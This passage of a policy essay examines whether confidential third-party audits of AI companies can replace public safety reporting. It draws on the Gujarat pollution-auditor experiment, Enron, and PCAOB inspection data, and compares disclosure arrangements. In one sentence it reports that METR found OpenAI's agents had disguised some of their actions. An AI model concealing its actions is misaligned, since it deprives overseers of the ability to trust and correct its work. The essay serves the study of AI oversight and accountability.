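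The comparison with AI is imperfect because an inspector can measure a chimney again, while two AI auditors might honestly disagree about whether monitoring makes up for a weak filter. It would be much easier to verify whether an advisory group recommended a delay, since a second auditor could read the same email. The random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy, because only a few organisations have the necessary skills.

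AI companies could adopt much of the idea without a new law. The board's safety committee could choose the auditor from a list that executives can't edit, and agree in advance on a fee covering several years so that one harsh report wouldn't end the contract. Anthropic already does part of this, since the LTBT must approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. California's registry could eventually provide the list, and a regulator could ask a second auditor to recheck a few decisions each year.

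## Can an audit take the place of public reporting?

An auditor can read evidence that would be dangerous to publish, so a company with a good audit may not need to publish it. But an audit can't replace a public account of what the company decided and whether anyone overruled the safety advisers. Readers have to trust the auditor, and experience in other industries suggests that this trust should depend on who hires, pays and checks the auditor. Even an honest audit opinion can omit facts that investors, employees and voters could use.

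### The argument for substitution

A company that wanted to publish less could argue as follows:

- Some of the evidence behind a safety decision is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish.
- An auditor can see this evidence in confidence.
- The auditor's opinion tells the public what it needs to know.
- The public therefore doesn't need to see the evidence.

Supporters of auditing accept much of this. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust, and that many industries already rely on auditors who review sensitive material and publish their conclusions. But they think AI companies should publish more than they do now. The Carnegie guide that Ziosi co-wrote likewise describes SB 53 as combining company disclosure with government checks.

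In the imagined release, the biologists' report contains sensitive evidence, but disclosing the override itself would help an attacker very little. The argument about sensitive evidence therefore justifies withholding at most the sensitive parts, not all of the evidence.

Auditors can see evidence in confidence, as METR did when it read passages that Anthropic had redacted. But how much they can see and repeat depends on the company. In the September essay proposing embedded evaluators, Amodei offered them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. According to Krywko, Anthropic could still redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

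Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because no responsible company could show an auditor its biological test results without some control over what the auditor published. Lilian Edwards has a better objection, which is that she expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and a company could call almost any internal memo proprietary. It would help if auditors could say publicly whether the redactions removed anything important, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

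The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the public can learn what it needs from the audit opinion. An auditor who depends on the company may soften the findings, and even an honest auditor may not address what readers want to know.

### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from the experiment by Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat. It covered 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, that were supposed to send the state regulator an annual audit of their air and water pollution.

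For two years, the researchers put about half of the plants under new rules, assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. In the first year, auditors earned 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, whatever the results. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. To measure accuracy, engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements.

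The other plants kept choosing their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. This was less than it would normally cost to take all the readings, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers had the colleges repeat measurements at some of these plants too. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the plants' own auditors had put 73% of readings just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% in that range, and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

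The results also show how little a favourable reading was worth under the old rules. The colleges found 55.7% of readings within the limit, and the auditors reported a further 28.8% as within it. If the auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, the share of favourable readings that were false was

28.8 / (55.7 + 28.8) ≈ 34%.

Under the new rules, the same calculation gives

5.4 / (61.5 + 5.4) ≈ 8%.

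A regulator who believed every favourable reading would therefore have been wrong about a third of the time under the old rules and about one time in twelve under the new ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator seldom used its harshest penalties on plants slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time.

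An AI company that overrules its advisers faces no such penalty if its own rules allow it to. An honest audit would affect its behaviour only if directors, customers or a regulator reacted to the findings. This supports Miranda Bogen's view, quoted by Rubio-Licht, that companies should be required to fix what outside evaluators find.

The experiment is also evidence that audits can work without publicity, since pollution fell even though the auditors reported only to the plants and the regulator. A confidential audit can reduce harm if an authority reads it and has the power and the will to act.

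### Six clients and few auditors

The researchers could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year. The six signatories to the White House accord will have very few auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI at the end of 2025, with perhaps 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. If only two organisations could properly test a filter for biological questions, assigning one at random would change little, and a regulator would hesitate to ban either for a lenient report.

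Auditors with few clients also risk depending too heavily on each one. Brundage and colleagues explain that in other fields, the usual warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from all six signatories and had no other clients would get nearly 17% from each. It would need other work, perhaps for smaller AI companies, to stay within either limit.

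A central fund like the one in Gujarat would avoid this problem, because no single company would be paying the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money could come instead from an industry levy, a regulator, business customers or insurers. They are especially interested in insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk. But an insurer loses nothing beyond the limit of the policy, so it has little financial reason to care how far a catastrophe exceeds that limit. Some insurers already exclude all harm from AI. A levy seems more promising, provided the companies that pay it don't control how the money is spent.

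Changing who pays auditors would not be enough, because they also need access. METR took no payment for its work on the Hugging Face break-in, yet its investigators worried that a harsh report might make companies less willing to give outsiders access. In Gujarat, plants under the new rules had to use the auditor the researchers assigned, but a company under a voluntary accord can choose a different auditor next time.

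The law required the plants to file audits, and the regulator could close those that didn't, but around 30% filed none in a typical year. Duflo and colleagues suspect that some especially dirty plants didn't file under the old rules. A regulator should therefore treat a missing AI audit as a warning sign and find out why the company didn't have one.

One advantage of a market with few auditors is that a firm with a valuable reputation has more to lose from approving something dangerous. Duflo and colleagues accept this, but add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight. They also propose assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn how a client works, as it would at an AI company with dozens of models.

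### What Enron changed

Brundage and colleagues use Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, to illustrate the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron hid debts and inflated its profits while its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts. The company went bankrupt in December 2001.

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a rule limiting any one client to 10% of an auditor's revenue would not have stopped it. But Enron was a huge client for the Houston office that handled the account, and the partners there had a strong reason to keep it happy. An AI auditor would need to make sure that no team's pay or promotion depended on one company, even if the firm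 as a whole could afford to lose that client.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and put a committee of each company's independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms. Financial auditing therefore has an answer to Desai's question about who will audit the auditors, which he asked about AI. But companies still pay for their own audits. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

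Two decades later, the PCAOB was still finding many audits deficient, including 46% of those it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose clients make up about 80% of the market value of listed American companies, did better. The table combines figures from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* with newer ones from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

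| Inspection year | Deficient audits among those inspected at the Big Four |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

"Deficient" here means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts may still have been correct, as PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte, where it found three deficient audits out of 64. The PCAOB also selects audits largely by risk, so these percentages don't apply to all audits. But they show that professional auditors often sign opinions without enough evidence, even though they have far more experience in their field than anyone has in auditing AI.

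The drop from 20% to 8% is harder to interpret. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, told Ho and Flook that it had invested $1 billion in technology and people. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, calls the results meaningful progress but cautions that inspections don't measure everything about a firm.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that PCAOB inspectors may have become more lenient. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings privately before the PCAOB publishes its report. Enforcement has also fallen, with 28 completed actions against auditors in 2025 before the chair left in July and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's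 *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

None of this proves that the PCAOB dropped findings it should have kept, and the blog's author admits to speculating. The law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential, so the public would see the same 8% whether the audits had improved or the inspectors had become more lenient.

Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to inspect AI auditors. To stop one government from capturing it, they suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members. That looks sensible given the PCAOB's recent history. But if this body also worked in private, people who couldn't see a company's evidence would have to trust both the company's auditor and the auditor's inspector.

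### Audited companies still publish their accounts

Financial auditing is a poor model for replacing public reporting with audits, because a listed company must publish its accounts as well as its auditor's opinion on whether they are fair. Readers can use the revenue, profits and debts in those accounts to reach a different conclusion from the auditor's.

James Chanos, an investor who began betting against Enron in November 2000, later told Congress that the company's public filings had made him suspicious. Its returns looked too low to him for such a celebrated business, and he couldn't make sense of its descriptions of deals with entities run by one of its executives. Enron's auditor, Andersen, had approved the accounts. If Enron had published only that approval, Chanos would not have had the figures and descriptions that made him suspicious.

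For the imagined release, the company would publish a short account of the decision, stating that its advisers recommended a six-week delay, that the chief executive launched on 1 March anyway, and why. The auditor would check this account against the original emails and test reports and state whether it was accurate and complete. Test details could stay private, just as companies publish their financial accounts but keep the underlying invoices and bank records private.

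### Who could use the information?

Three hypothetical companies each launch a model. Company A's advisers recommend a six-week delay, and the company waits. Company B gets the same advice but launches immediately, as its framework allows. Company C gives a harmless model to three customers a day before a required review. An auditor checking whether each company followed its own rules would pass A and B and fail C.

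Anyone who saw only those results would think B was as careful as A and more careful than C. The auditor would have made no mistake, but the results would not show which company took the biggest risk. Readers would also miss different things.

| Reader | What they could do | What they would need to know | What a bare pass or fail leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Demand a fix or seek a penalty | The advice, the decision and the evidence | How serious the risk was and who accepted it |
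| Investor | Sell shares or question directors | Whether a safety dispute could delay a product or lead to a lawsuit | Whether there was a dispute |
| Employee | Correct a false account or alert the board | Which recommendations the auditor saw | Whether the auditor knew about an objection |
| Rival | Fix the same weakness in its own model | What kind of safeguard failed | The weakness, and whether it was fixable |
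| Voter | Support stricter or looser rules | How often each company overrules its advisers | Whether overrides are common or rare |

Public reporting is useful even to employees with inside information, because they can check it against what they know. If a company falsely reports that its advisory group supported a launch, an adviser who remembers recommending a delay can recognise that the statement is false. The same adviser can't do much with an audit result of "pass", because the auditor might have seen the recommendation and found that the chief executive was entitled to reject it, or might never have seen it.

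Companies have most reason to worry about rivals reading their disclosures, and rivals have little need to know why a particular launch date mattered commercially. But rivals should get some safety information. OpenAI, for example, may lower its own safety requirements in response to a rival's unsafe release. If it knew only whether the rival had passed or failed an audit, it might misjudge the rival's safeguards and weaken its own for no good reason.

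Voters need much less technical detail than regulators, but they need every company to report it in the same form. A count of how often companies released models against safety advice would help voters judge whether the present rules work, but a list of six passed audits would not, especially if each company had written its own standard.

### Three ways to divide the information

A company could publish a full report with as few redactions as possible. It could instead give an auditor confidential access and publish only the auditor's opinion. Or it could send a confidential report to a regulator and publish a notice whenever an executive or board overruled safety advice. The table applies each arrangement to the imagined launch.

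| | Full public report | Confidential audit with a public opinion | Confidential report to a regulator with a public override notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the sensitive evidence | Anyone, apart from redacted parts | The auditor | The regulator |
| What the public learns | The company's account of the advice, the decision and much of the evidence | Whether the company met the auditor's criteria | That the chief executive launched against advice to wait |
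| Who could notice a false statement | Staff and outside experts | Mainly the auditor | The regulator, and staff who know what the advisers recommended |
| Biggest weakness | The company can leave out bad news | A lenient auditor can mislead everyone | A weak regulator may do nothing |

The main advantage of a full public report is that readers don't have to rely on one organisation's judgement. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published its framework and its safety report. A biologist, a journalist and a former employee might each notice a different problem. But the company still writes the report, and Brundage and colleagues warn that outsiders can rarely tell whether it has softened or withheld a negative finding. Publishing everything would also help attackers and might discourage frank advice.

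The strongest argument for confidential audits is that they can reveal more than company-written reports. METR found that an answer was missing from Anthropic's staff survey and that OpenAI's agents had disguised some of their actions. Readers of the companies' own reports could not have known about either.

In both cases, though, METR published its findings at length. If it had given only a one-line opinion on Anthropic's report, it might have written that it agreed the risk was very low, and readers would have missed its view that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies publish a summary of each audit, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. That would be much better than a pass or fail result, as long as the summary included any override the auditor found.

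Reporting to a regulator suits evidence that is too dangerous to publish but urgent enough to need action. The Gujarat results support this, since pollution fell without public reports. Unlike a private auditor, a regulator may also be able to demand documents the company would rather withhold. If the imagined company had to report the override before 1 March, a regulator with the right powers could stop the launch.

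Under confidential regulation, outsiders may not notice when an overseer becomes lenient, as the PCAOB figures illustrate. The public notice would help because people who knew that a company had launched a model against its advisers' recommendation could at least ask what the regulator had done about it. They still wouldn't know whether the chief executive had a good reason. The regulator would also need enough technical staff to check the notice.

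A company could combine these arrangements by publishing its account of a decision, letting an auditor check that account and sending the most sensitive evidence to a regulator. This would cost more than any one of them alone, but much of the work would overlap because all three need the same recommendation, decision and test reports.

### When a weak audit is worse than none

A hospital that knows nobody has checked a model may run its own tests or keep the model away from patient records, but it may skip those precautions if it reads that an auditor has approved the model. Brundage and colleagues see a benefit in shared audits because customers could rely on them instead of each evaluating a model themselves. This saves a lot of effort when the audit is good, but a bad audit can lead many hospitals to make the same mistake at once.

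A lenient audit could also protect the company in court. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies and their customers show that they took reasonable care. If the imagined company's auditor had checked only whether the right people signed the right forms, the company might present the audit as evidence that it had launched the model carefully. A patient harmed by the model would have to persuade a jury that the audit had missed the important question.

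Many people believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors see their job as more limited. Auditors call this difference the "expectations gap". It could be wider for AI, because few customers know what a safety audit involves and the criteria are still unsettled. An auditor who has checked a company's paperwork but not its safeguards should say so next to the conclusion, where customers such as hospital managers will see it.
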